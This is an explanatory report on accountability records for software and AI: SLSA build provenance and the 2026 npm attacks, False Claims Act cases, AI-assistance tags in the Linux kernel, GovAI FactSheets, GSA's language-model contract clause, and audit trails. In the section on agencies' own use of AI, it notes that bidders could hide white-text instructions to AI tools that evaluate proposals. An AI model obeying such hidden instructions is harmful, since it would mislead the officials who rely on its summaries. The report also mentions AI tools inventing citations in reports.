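The best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which an open-source security foundation maintains. SLSA's recommended format uses in-toto, a general format for signed statements about steps in a software supply chain. The main fields are these:

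| Field | What it records | What a buyer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Name and hash of the finished file | Whether the statement belongs to this exact file |
| Builder | Identity of the build system | Who ran the build, and how well protected the system was |
| Source | Code repository and exact version | Which code went in |
| Parameters | Build instructions and settings | Whether anyone built the file in an unusual way |
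| Other inputs | Components and tools that the build fetched | What else could have affected the result |
| Run details | Run number, start and end times | Where to find the build's own logs |

The list of other inputs doesn't have to be complete, so a buyer can't treat it as an SBOM.

How much the statement is worth depends on the build system that signs it. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
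|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| L2 | A hosted build system generates and signs it | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The build system is hardened | Tampering during the build |

At L3, one build must not be able to influence another or access the key used to sign the provenance. L3 is the level designed for attacks like the one on SolarWinds, in which hackers tampered with software during the build.

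A buyer, or more often the buyer's software, checks provenance in roughly this order:

1. Check the signature against the keys of build systems the buyer already trusts.
2. Compute the file's hash and compare it with the subject.
3. Look up which SLSA level the builder reaches.
4. Compare the builder, source and parameters with what the buyer expects for this program.
5. If necessary, do the same for the program's components.

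The fourth step takes some preparation because the buyer needs to know in advance where the program should come from. A buyer who skips this step could accept a malicious program that an attacker built on a reputable build system, because its provenance would be valid.

### A swapped release and a faithful build

Three attacks in 2026 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, illustrate what provenance can detect.

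On 31 March an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a package that programs use to send requests over the web, and published version 1.14.1. Its code was identical to version 1.14.0 except for one new component, plain-crypto-js, which installed malware that could control the user's computer. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compares npm's entries for the two versions. An automated build on GitHub, a site where developers store code, had published 1.14.0, while the attacker had uploaded 1.14.1 directly from the stolen account. Endor Labs found no matching version in the axios source repository.

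A buyer following SLSA's steps would have stopped at once, because version 1.14.1 came with no provenance. If the attacker had attached the provenance from 1.14.0, the hashes wouldn't have matched, and if the attacker had written and signed a new statement, the key wouldn't have belonged to a build system the buyer trusted. But npm didn't require any of these checks, and its registry doesn't reject a package that lacks provenance when the project's earlier releases had it (VentureBeat, 2026). The malicious version was available for about three hours.

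The attacker also published a malicious version in the older 0.x series. The project still published that series with an ordinary access token, so missing provenance there would probably not have looked suspicious.

In the attack on Red Hat, a large business software company, an infected add-on for a code editor gave an intruder control of an employee's GitHub account. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the intruder used the account to put malicious code into the source of 32 packages. Red Hat's own build process then turned that code into packages, which reached npm on 1 June. Their provenance was valid and accurate because, as the security research team Unit 42 puts it, the "packages really were built by that pipeline".

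In this case the signature and hash would have passed verification, and the builder and repository would have been the expected ones. The provenance identified the exact version of the code, so investigators would have known where to look afterwards. Checking it beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because the build was correct and the fault was in the source.

A record of code review could also have helped. The newest version of SLSA adds a track for source code, which can record whether a second person reviewed a change. The intruder's changes had bypassed review, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026), so a buyer who insisted on proof of review would have refused the packages. Reviewers can still miss malicious code or write it themselves. Red Hat found that none of its products had included the compromised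 packages.

The attack on TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, fell between the other two in both date and type. On 11 May an outsider submitted a change to the project, and an automated check ran the change with more privileges than it should have. This let the attacker plant a file in a cache that the official release process later used. The planted code stole the release process's temporary credentials and published 84 malicious package files. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the files' provenance named the correct builder, repository and workflow.

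Some reports said that these packages had L3 provenance. SLSA disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, and L3 prohibits the kind of shared cache that the attacker poisoned. SLSA is technically right, but a buyer who had insisted on L3 would also have had to reject TanStack's legitimate releases, and the difference between L2 and L3 is easy to miss when a website displays the same tick for both.

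| | axios | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker interfered | After the build, with a separate upload | During the build | In the source code |
| Valid provenance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected builder and repository | Nothing to compare | Yes | Yes |
| Record that could have exposed it | Ordinary provenance | The build's own result | Proof of code review |

The last entry for TanStack concerns whether its release runs succeeded. The release process had run tests, and the two runs that published the malicious packages were marked as failures. The usual tools for checking provenance don't check whether a run failed. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

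A customer could also get the same program from a rebuilder, an independent party that builds it again from the same source code. A rebuilder wouldn't have shared TanStack's poisoned cache, but it would have reproduced Red Hat's malicious code.

Provenance did not make the hijacked axios release look legitimate, because the attacker bypassed the automated build. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland argues, though, that provenance would have done so, because the attacker controlled the real maintainer's account. The attacker also had the maintainer's GitHub account, and a more patient attacker might have used it to do what the intruder at Red Hat did two months later.

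### What false statements have cost

The attestation form warned that wilfully false answers could be a crime, but no prosecution for such answers appears to be public. Suppliers had more reason to fear the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by having an executive sign "to the best of my knowledge" without asking its engineers, although New York's law on synthetic performers might protect an advertiser that didn't ask.

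In July 2025 the biotechnology company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle US Justice Department allegations about genetic sequencing machines it sold to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The department alleged that the machines' software had security weaknesses and that Illumina had falsely claimed the software met recognised cybersecurity standards. The department argued that these claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses. Illumina settled without a court finding it liable.

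A former Illumina manager started the case by suing on the government's behalf, as the Act allows, and received $1.9 million, or about 19% of the settlement. A whistleblower can provide information from inside the company that doesn't depend on the signer, which a self-attestation cannot. The reward also gives employees a reason to read what their executives sign.

Illumina's sales ended before the common form existed, so M-26-05 doesn't protect suppliers from similar cases, but it may make some of them harder for the government to win. Under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, a 2016 Supreme Court decision, a false statement has to be material, meaning it would matter to the government's decision to pay. When M-22-18 prohibited agencies from using software without an attestation, the government had a good argument that attestations mattered. A supplier can now reply that many agencies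 don't ask for them, though that reply would be weak if the agency had written the form into its contract.

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. Part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described practices such as strong passwords and access controls. The SEC alleged that internal messages and presentations contradicted the statement. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the fraud claims over the Security Statement continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, without a trial or penalty, and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

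SolarWinds had separately agreed to pay $26 million to settle a lawsuit by investors, but it paid the SEC nothing after one of the worst breaches in US history. Illumina paid millions over weaknesses that nobody was known to have exploited. The consequences of a false security statement evidently depend less on the damage than on who can sue, under which law, and whether they keep pursuing the case.

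### Recording AI's part in code

The attestation form had no question about whether AI had written any of a supplier's code, and CISA's minimum elements don't cover this either. CISA mentions separate guidance for AI systems, but that guidance is about AI models inside a product, not AI tools used to write it. CISA advises suppliers to list code that a developer has copied from another project, so that someone can find it if the original has a flaw. But an AI assistant may reproduce existing code without identifying the source, in which case the developer won't know what to list.

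The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. Contributors send proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, a patch made with AI help should include the line "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model). Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. That person must also review the AI's work and take full responsibility for it.

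This seems a fair way to assign responsibility, because the contributor chooses whether to use AI, can test the result and doesn't have to send it. But the tag depends entirely on the contributor's honesty. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for the rule, promised to put it in writing but didn't commit to enforcing it. *[PATCH] docs*, a proposed addition to the contributor instructions, says omitting the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

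The tag originally had to name the AI tool and the model's version. In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed removing both, arguing that they gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the change and asked whether it would satisfy at least one maintainer who had been deleting the tags before accepting patches. The kernel project has since adopted the shorter form.

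If a model is found to make a particular security mistake often, the kernel's developers will no longer be able to search for its patches. That search would never have been reliable, though, because it would have missed every untagged patch. A short tag that most people use may be more useful than a detailed one that annoys them. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, suggested recording how the contributor had used AI, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and reported that it was easy to teach a coding agent to add this itself. Knowing that AI wrote the tests as well as the code is probably more useful to a reviewer than knowing the model's name.

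The kernel has stricter instructions for AI tools that look for bugs. The tool should try to reproduce the bug, build and test its fix, and state anything it couldn't do. Maintainers had been wasting time on unverified reports.

Coding tools can also record their own work. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a draft format called Agent Trace. It links lines in a file to the AI conversation that produced them and can mark lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. This would be much more precise than one tag for a whole patch. But the editor can only track what happens inside it, so code that a developer copies from a chatbot in a browser might well look human-written.

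| Record | What software can fill in | What rests on someone's honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation form | Nothing | All of it, unless an outside assessor replaces the signature |
| SBOM | Components that a scanning tool finds | Whether the supplier withholds any and admits it |
| Build provenance | File hash, builder, source and settings | Whether the source code is what it appears to be |
| "Assisted-by" tag | The tag, if a coding agent adds it | Whether the contributor uses it and leaves it in |
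| Agent Trace | Lines that a participating tool wrote | Anything that came from another tool |

### The four questions

A software supplier now has to give a federal agency an attestation or an SBOM only if the agency asks for one. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source code generally don't have to give anyone a record, and M-22-18 exempted software that an agency obtained from them directly and for free.

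An agency could not verify the attestation form without asking for more evidence. Build provenance is far easier to check, but few organisations can check it for every component they use. SLSA addresses this with a signed summary from a verifier the buyer trusts. This saves the buyer work but adds another party to rely on.

A supplier that makes a false statement to the government can lose a lot of money, especially if an employee reports it. Since January, suppliers that provide no statement have faced few consequences unless a contract requires one. In open-source projects, the usual penalty is a rejected patch. There was no false statement to punish when an attacker stole an axios maintainer's account, because the maintainer had two-factor authentication on and couldn't explain what had gone wrong.

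People harmed by a breach get little from the attestation form. Agencies kept the forms unless the supplier chose to publish them, and a False Claims Act settlement compensates the government and the whistleblower, not the person whose data leaked. Records for open-source packages are mostly public, so victims can read them without suing, but the records may not stay available. Datadog used npm's entry for axios 1.14.1 to trace the account takeover. When npm removed the malicious version, the detailed entry disappeared from its public service, and only the time of publication remained.

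## What US public buyers ask of AI vendors

Many American cities, counties and states were already using a common form for AI products, the AI FactSheet, when the White House withdrew the federal form on software security in January 2026. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about what a system does, what data went into it and how well it performs. The federal government has since taken a different approach through the General Services Administration (GSA), whose contract clause on language models took effect on 19 October 2026.

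Both instruments mainly cover AI that a government buys. A consultant who sells the government a report written with AI may therefore have no obligations under either.

### What vendors write on the FactSheet

Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed ones. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined the 39 sheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two researchers separately rated each sheet's level of disclosure, using a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, and then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

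| Topic | Result for the 39 sheets | Example of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 got the highest score | Performance will "totally depend on the use case" |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle one | "tens of thousands of images" |
| Performance | 21 reported no results | A measure such as word error rate, without a score |
| Governance | Most got the lowest score | A blank field or a broken link |

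The researchers scored how much information a vendor gave, not whether it was true, so a detailed but false description of a dataset could have scored well. These vendors had also chosen to deal with the coalition, so other vendors may disclose less.

Of the 21 vendors that reported no performance results, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no numbers. Those that did report results often left out what they had tested. One sheet claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which tells a city very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers 97% of easy questions correctly and 62% of hard ones, and that 80% of the vendor's test questions were easy. Its score is

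0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%

If half of residents' questions are hard, the same chatbot answers only 79.5% of all the questions correctly. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, which would at least have let a city compare their products.

The coalition's own reviewers mostly check whether a sheet is complete, and Brandes's tests showed how little that kind of check can catch.

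### Why the answers are thin

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they expect anything they write to a government to become public. One said, "Everything's FOIAed," referring to the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. That law and similar state laws generally exempt trade secrets, but a small company without a lawyer can't be sure an official will apply the exemption. The registry makes the worry more reasonable, because competitors can read many of the sheets without filing a request.

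Competition was a related concern. A vendor that had worked out good prompts or a clever way to adapt a model didn't want to describe them, because "that's our edge". Others couldn't answer some of the questions. Many build on a model from a company such as OpenAI and don't know what data it was trained on, which is beyond their accountability horizon. Several participants suggested that the form include standard answers for common models.

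These are good reasons for withholding training data and methods, but they don't explain the missing test results nearly as well. An accuracy score reveals little about how a product works, and a vendor that knows nothing about its supplier's training data can still test its own chatbot. Some vendors may not have run a proper test, or may not have liked the result. Others may have treated the form as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and another answered the performance question by citing the time its customers would save on writing reports.

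Buyers don't always ask vendors for more information. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the city's problem. That is a sensible question, but a vendor's sales staff will answer it even if no form requires them to.

The form would be more useful if vendors had to mark each missing answer as "not known", "withheld" or "not tested", much as CISA recommends for lists of software components. A city could then ask the vendor to share withheld information in confidence, ask the model's developer for what the vendor doesn't know, and run its own trial of anything the vendor hasn't tested.

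### The FactSheet as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues think the FactSheet can still help governments by starting a relationship in which a vendor gradually discloses more. They draw on Bovens's account of accountability as a relationship. One agency official described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it felt safe doing so, and the agency and vendor then worked together to improve the system. If a vendor claims that it manages bias through "mandatory human review", a city could ask who reviews what and how often the reviewers overrule the system.

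They recommend that the coalition not certify products based on the sheets alone. Governments should combine the sheets with independent audits, pilots and their own tests, and could also ask each other how a product has performed.

Using the form to start a dialogue with vendors seems better than using it to rank them. But the evidence that dialogue helps comes from interviews. The researchers did not follow purchases over time to see whether vendors gave fuller answers or cities bought better products. Small governments, which a common form is supposed to help most, may also lack the staff to ask good follow-up questions. And if vendors give the useful answers in a private meeting, residents will still find only the vague ones in the registry. A city could fix this by adding the agreed answers to the published sheet, except for real trade secrets.

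A city has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. For its discussions with vendors to matter, it needs to hold them before choosing one and then write the important answers into the contract.

### GSA's clause on language models

GSA puts its requirements in the contract from the start, through clause 552.239-7001, which governs the protection of government data in large language models. GSA issued the clause at the end of September in memorandum RGO-2026-01 as a "class deviation", which lets the agency depart from its own purchasing regulation before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts.

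According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026), the clause covers contracts in which the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent, or an office tool with a language model as a material feature, if government data goes into the model or comes out of it.

Suppose a federal agency hires a company to supply a chatbot that answers staff questions about internal travel rules. The company is the prime contractor, since it deals with the government directly. It hires one firm to adapt a language model and another to run and monitor it, and both handle the agency's data. The prime contractor then has these main duties:

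1. It must use "best efforts" to vet both firms before choosing them and to oversee them afterwards.
2. It must include the clause in its contracts with them. The clause therefore flows down to firms that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI that processes government data.
3. It must be able to demonstrate compliance, using these contract terms, attestations from the subcontractors and a record of its own vetting.
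4. It must notify the contracting officer of a material violation within 72 hours.

The prime contractor also has seven days to report a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. This is useful because a developer can update a model long after the vendor has filled in every form. But the prime contractor may not know about the update, so it would have to keep testing the chatbot to notice that its answers had become worse.

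The 72-hour limit could be hard to meet in a longer chain. If the 72 hours start when the violation happens, and a hosting company, the firm that hired it and the prime contractor each take 24 hours to pass the news on, the limit expires just as the prime contractor is ready to tell the government. A prime contractor will therefore probably want its subcontractors to report within a few hours. In this case, passing a duty down the chain would make a failure easier to find.

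A subcontractor's attestation adds less. The prime contractor can show it to GSA, but the agency still has only the word of a company it didn't hire. GSA also asks for a record of vetting, but how useful that record is will depend on whether the prime contractor inspected anything or only collected signatures.

The government can also run automated tests on the model, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on documents, and it can stop using the model at any time. If it terminates an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may have to pay the costs of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Unlike an illustrator with an uncapped indemnity, the contractor can calculate the most it could owe for decommissioning before signing and perhaps buy insurance for it.

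The clause also takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting terms of service. This protects the government, but could leave a small prime contractor bound by conflicting terms with two larger parties. If a model developer's standard terms let it keep data that the clause requires the contractor to protect, the contractor can't comply without changing developers. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* warned of such conflicts when GSA published its first draft, and advised companies to review their existing agreements.

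### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 6 March 2026, was meant for all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", not just language models. It would also have prohibited the use of foreign AI systems in performing GSA contracts. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), a legal blog post, describes a duty to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, all AI systems used in performing it. This duty was the closest GSA came to requiring a general record of AI use.

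On 17 June, GSA narrowed its proposal to language models that process government data. But *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the requirements would still have reached every developer, operator, integrator and service provider in the chain, including some with no part in the government's contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes flow-down terms and attestations as two ways for a contractor to show due diligence under that draft. The final clause includes both, along with documentation of the vetting.

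| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI capabilities the government buys and AI used in performing contracts | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys, if they handle its data |
| AI the contractor uses in its own work | Disclose within 30 days of award | Possibly covered | Exempt unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |
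| Companies further down the chain | Service providers as well as contractors | Four kinds of company, defined by role | Subcontractors that handle government data |

Industry groups wanted most of these changes. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that companies can answer only for what they control. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed some of the June revisions but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer may not know that a contractor is using it, let alone sign an attestation. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) worried about the burden on small firms. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal.

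Nvidia's head of external affairs wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA adopted much of this principle. It makes sense for leaks, since a company that never receives the agency's data can't leak it. But it deals poorly with errors, because a developer that never sees government data may still have caused the chatbot's wrong answers.

Critics outside the industry also worried about politics. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and GSA's earlier drafts repeated that phrase. The final clause mostly drops it and instead calls for contractors to make reasonable efforts to put accuracy first. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries called the result a significant improvement but thought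 officials could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor.

One reason is that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. Vendors don't know either, so they can't tell which results to record or when they have breached the contract. A record supports accountability only if both sides know the standard by which it will be judged.

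### Would the clause reach a consultant's report?

The final clause is left out of a contract if the contractor uses language models only in its internal systems. Will adds that the contractor must not deliver the tools to the government or give it access to them, and that the contracting officer must not have "otherwise identified" them.

Suppose a federal agency hires a consultant to review a benefits system, and the consultant writes part of the report with AI. Applying the clause to several versions of this contract gives the following results:

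| How the consultant uses AI | Does the clause apply? |
|---|---|
| Drafts the report with a chatbot on the firm's own account | No |
| Pastes the agency's unpublished files into that chatbot | Apparently not, as long as the chatbot remains an internal tool |
| Works with a chatbot that the agency has bought | Yes, to the agency's contract with the chatbot's supplier |
| Delivers the report with a chatbot that answers officials' questions about it | Yes |
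| Uses its own chatbot, which the contracting officer has identified | Yes |

The second row is surprising because the clause is about protecting government data, yet the consultant wouldn't have to provide the attestations or 72-hour notice it requires. Other federal rules and the contract's confidentiality terms would still apply to the files.

Deloitte's report for the Australian government shows how much the exemption could matter. If a US agency had bought it under GSA's clause, the clause would have covered the client-hosted tool but not ChatGPT or MyAssist, which Deloitte blamed for the false citations.

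Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, thought the June draft could apply to a contractor that used a language model to prepare its deliverables. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, called this the draft's "sleeper issue". GSA has now settled the question in the contractors' favour.

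Its reasons have some merit. Many office programs now include AI, so a list of every AI system a contractor uses would be long, soon out of date and mostly useless. But the argument that companies can answer only for what they control doesn't justify exempting the consultant. A consultant can't inspect a model's training data, but it can easily find out whether its staff used a chatbot and whether anyone checked the results.

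Even the March draft might not have kept false citations out of a report. A list that included MyAssist would have shown the agency that the firm used it, but not that MyAssist had altered the footnotes. Australia's new contract terms have much the same weakness.

A contracting officer could bring the consultant's drafting tool under the clause by identifying it. That would presumably also trigger the rules on data, subcontractors and foreign control, which would be a lot of work if the agency only wants to know who checked the footnotes. It would be simpler to add a separate sentence to the consultant's contract requiring the firm to state which parts of the report AI helped produce and to confirm that a named person has opened every source.

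### AI disclosure in bids

An agency could also ask about AI before it chooses a contractor. Under GSA's March draft, agencies would have received the information only after the award, too late to use it to compare bidders. Some local governments request a FactSheet during early discussions, and others make it part of the formal procurement.

The White House Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, leaves most of this to agencies. It advises them to consider whether a call for bids should require suppliers to disclose AI use in performing the contract. An agency that commissions a report without thinking about AI may therefore not ask the supplier to disclose whether it used any.

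California's terms for technology contracts go further. The state can disqualify a bidder that fails to disclose generative AI in its offer. After the award, a contractor must report plans to use generative AI for a deliverable if it would materially affect a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. The state can terminate the contract if the contractor fails to report this. The reporting duty could cover the consultant, depending on the type of contract and how "materially" is interpreted. A Californian contractor could sincerely dismiss citation work as formatting, as Deloitte's staff seem to have done.

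A bidder may have used a chatbot to write its proposal, or it may plan to use AI in the work itself. Agencies have more reason to ask about AI use in the work, because it affects what they will receive, who will see their data and perhaps what they should pay. If AI has cut a consultant's research time from 200 hours to 50, for instance, an agency that pays by the hour would want to know before agreeing to a budget of 200 hours.

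Checking the claims in the proposal itself is usually more useful than asking how the bidder wrote it. The Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, took this approach to legal arguments in 2025, when it dismissed a protest by Oready, a company that had repeatedly cited nonexistent decisions. The office could look up the citations, so it didn't need a declaration about AI.

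### Agencies' own use of AI

Bidders complain that agencies ask them for this openness but don't offer it in return. As of late October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The FAR Council writes the federal government's main purchasing rules. Without a rule on AI evaluation, a company can lose a contract and never learn that the agency used software to screen its proposal.

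Two of the nine vendor representatives whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked on tools for evaluating proposals. Suppose an agency uses such a tool to summarise 40 bids, and one summary leaves out an appendix describing the company's safety record. The official reads the summary and marks the company down. The company may be able to ask for an explanation of its score, but an official who doesn't know the summary was incomplete could honestly give a wrong one.

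The company could file a protest, which would usually require the agency to produce the records behind its decision. Those records would be much more helpful if they included the summary, the name of the tool and a note of whether an official had read the full proposal. If nobody kept the summary, the company would see a low score but couldn't tell where it came from.

Agencies have a fair reason not to announce every detail in advance, because a bidder that knows which tool will read its proposal could hide instructions to the software in white text on a white page. But an agency could tell all bidders beforehand that it uses AI, and name the tool after the award. This would be a small burden on the agency and might make contractors more willing to answer questions about their own use of AI.

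### The four questions

A vendor gives its FactSheet to the coalition or directly to a government. Under GSA's clause, subcontractors must give attestations to the prime contractor, which must give notices and documentation to the contracting officer. Neither the FactSheet nor the clause generally requires a consultant to record AI use in a report. No acquisition rule requires agencies to tell bidders about the use of AI in evaluations.

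A government can't verify a typical FactSheet because the vendor leaves out the test data and often the results, but it can run its own trial if it has the staff. GSA's right to test the model makes the vendor's performance claims easier to check, but it doesn't help verify a subcontractor's attestation about how it stores data. Someone would have to inspect the systems or records of them to do that.

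A vendor with a vague FactSheet may lose a sale if the buyer reads it carefully, but the published registry suggests that many vendors aren't worried about this. A federal contractor that breaches GSA's clause can lose the order and have to pay decommissioning costs. The contractor can pursue a subcontractor that signed a false attestation, and the government might have a claim under the False Claims Act if someone lied to get paid.

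A resident who gets wrong advice from a city's chatbot may be able to look up its FactSheet, and would probably learn who made the chatbot and what it was for. That could be enough to complain to the right company, but probably not to show that the city should have expected the mistake. Someone harmed by a federal chatbot would have to request the contract records from the agency, which may withhold trade secrets. If a consultant's AI-assisted report caused the harm, there might be no record to request unless the contracting officer had asked for one.

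## Audit trails and the people who keep them

A consultant may keep a record of its AI use even if it doesn't owe one to a federal agency. Many companies log what their software does, and if an AI-assisted report turns out to be wrong, those logs may be the only evidence of how the firm wrote it. Whether the logs help depends partly on the software and partly on the staff, who choose which tools to use, what to record and sometimes what to change afterwards.

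### Approvals, waivers and a chain of hashes

An audit trail is a time-ordered log from which someone can later reconstruct what happened. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose one for organisations that build or run language models. Software adds an entry whenever someone trains a model, tests it, puts it into service or changes its settings. People add three other kinds of entry:

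- an approval, such as permission to put a model into service
- a waiver, which lets a team skip a normal control for a limited time or purpose
- an attestation, for instance about licences or the completeness of the tests

Each of these identifies the person responsible, the reason, what the decision covers and any conditions. Ordinary technical logs often leave such decisions out. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank can use the trail to find which version was running that day, what instructions it had and who had approved it. Without the trail, the bank might have to search emails and configuration files.

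The design would also suit creative work. Here is how the studio in the shoe advertisement might log its part, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production lead approves generative fill for the billboards | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Retoucher extends the coastline | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Production lead waives the search for similar pictures | b204 | 19fa |
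| 4 | Production lead approves the picture for delivery | 19fa | e65d |

The software computes each hash from the entry's contents and the previous hash. The first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. If a photographer complains and the production lead then changes entry 3 to "search completed", the new text no longer produces the hash 19fa, so a program that recomputes the chain reports a mismatch at that entry.

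A production lead with control of the whole file could get around this by recomputing the hashes of entries 3 and 4 as well. Deleting entry 4 would be easier, because the hashes of the first three entries would still match. To detect either change, someone outside the studio needs a copy of the latest hash made before the change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding signatures or registering the log with an outside timestamping service. The studio could also email the latest hash to the agency with every delivery.

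To show that the design works, the paper presents a small Python library that attaches to common tools for training and running models, along with a program that checks the chain. It includes no experiment with users, so it is unknown whether staff would fill in the approvals honestly or whether investigators would find faults any faster. The paper recommends field experiments on whether such logs change behaviour.

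### Private and shared accounts

An audit trail can't record work done outside the tools it covers, such as a cliff that the retoucher generates on a private account and imports as an ordinary picture. A log of the tool that Deloitte's Australian client had approved would also have missed the invented citations.

Shared accounts cause a different problem, which came up in a dispute between the construction management company Venergy and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA had ended a contract with Venergy, and Venergy claimed about $4.23 million for delays. During the exchange of evidence, Venergy handed over altered audited financial statements. *Discovery Fraud Comes at a Price* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) reports that someone had covered billing information with electronic white boxes and changed figures and commentary. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals found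 that the changes were intentional and supported a larger claim, and it put the overstatement at more than $1.1 million.

Venergy's chief executive and its outside accountant both testified that they had not altered anything. The chief executive said that a former employee who was enthusiastic about Grok, an AI chatbot, would have had access to the chief executive's Adobe Acrobat account, but the chief executive did not know whether that employee had made the changes. The board concluded that Venergy may have used Grok, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026). The evidence of AI use is thin, since anyone can add a white box with an ordinary PDF editor. An audit trail might not have shown who made the changes, because if two people used the same Acrobat account, its log would probably have listed both people's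 edits under the chief executive's name.

The VA discovered the problem because its expert couldn't reconcile the statements with information the department already had. That independent information was more useful than any feature of the documents. In August 2026 the board dismissed Venergy's $4.23 million claim as a sanction, though Venergy can still contest the termination and the VA can still pursue its own claim for about $1.84 million. The board also found that Venergy had not contacted the former employee or investigated who had made the changes.

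Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law expert who welcomed GSA's final clause, told Nextgov/FCW that catching AI fraud currently depends on whistleblowers or on mistakes bad enough for a person to notice. She expects detection to get harder as the tools improve.

### How record-keeping changes work

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems about the records their organisations keep. Some of the main results were:

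| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The organisation records information automatically | 87% |
| It keeps some records by hand | 47% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| The organisation found problems in its records | 16% |
| Outsiders had queried or challenged the records | 11% |

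Of the 58 people who saw organisational changes, 50 called them positive. One said staff had become "more careful" with orders and customer details.

The researchers call the wider effect "accountability capture". To make work recordable, an organisation has to divide it into steps that a computer can track, and employees then adjust their behaviour to the tracking. The term builds on computer scientist Philip Agre's 1993 account of how companies reorganise work for computers. The paper's example is "coffee badging". When a company counts office visits by entry card, employees tap in, stay briefly and leave, so the attendance data looks right although hardly anyone is working there. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

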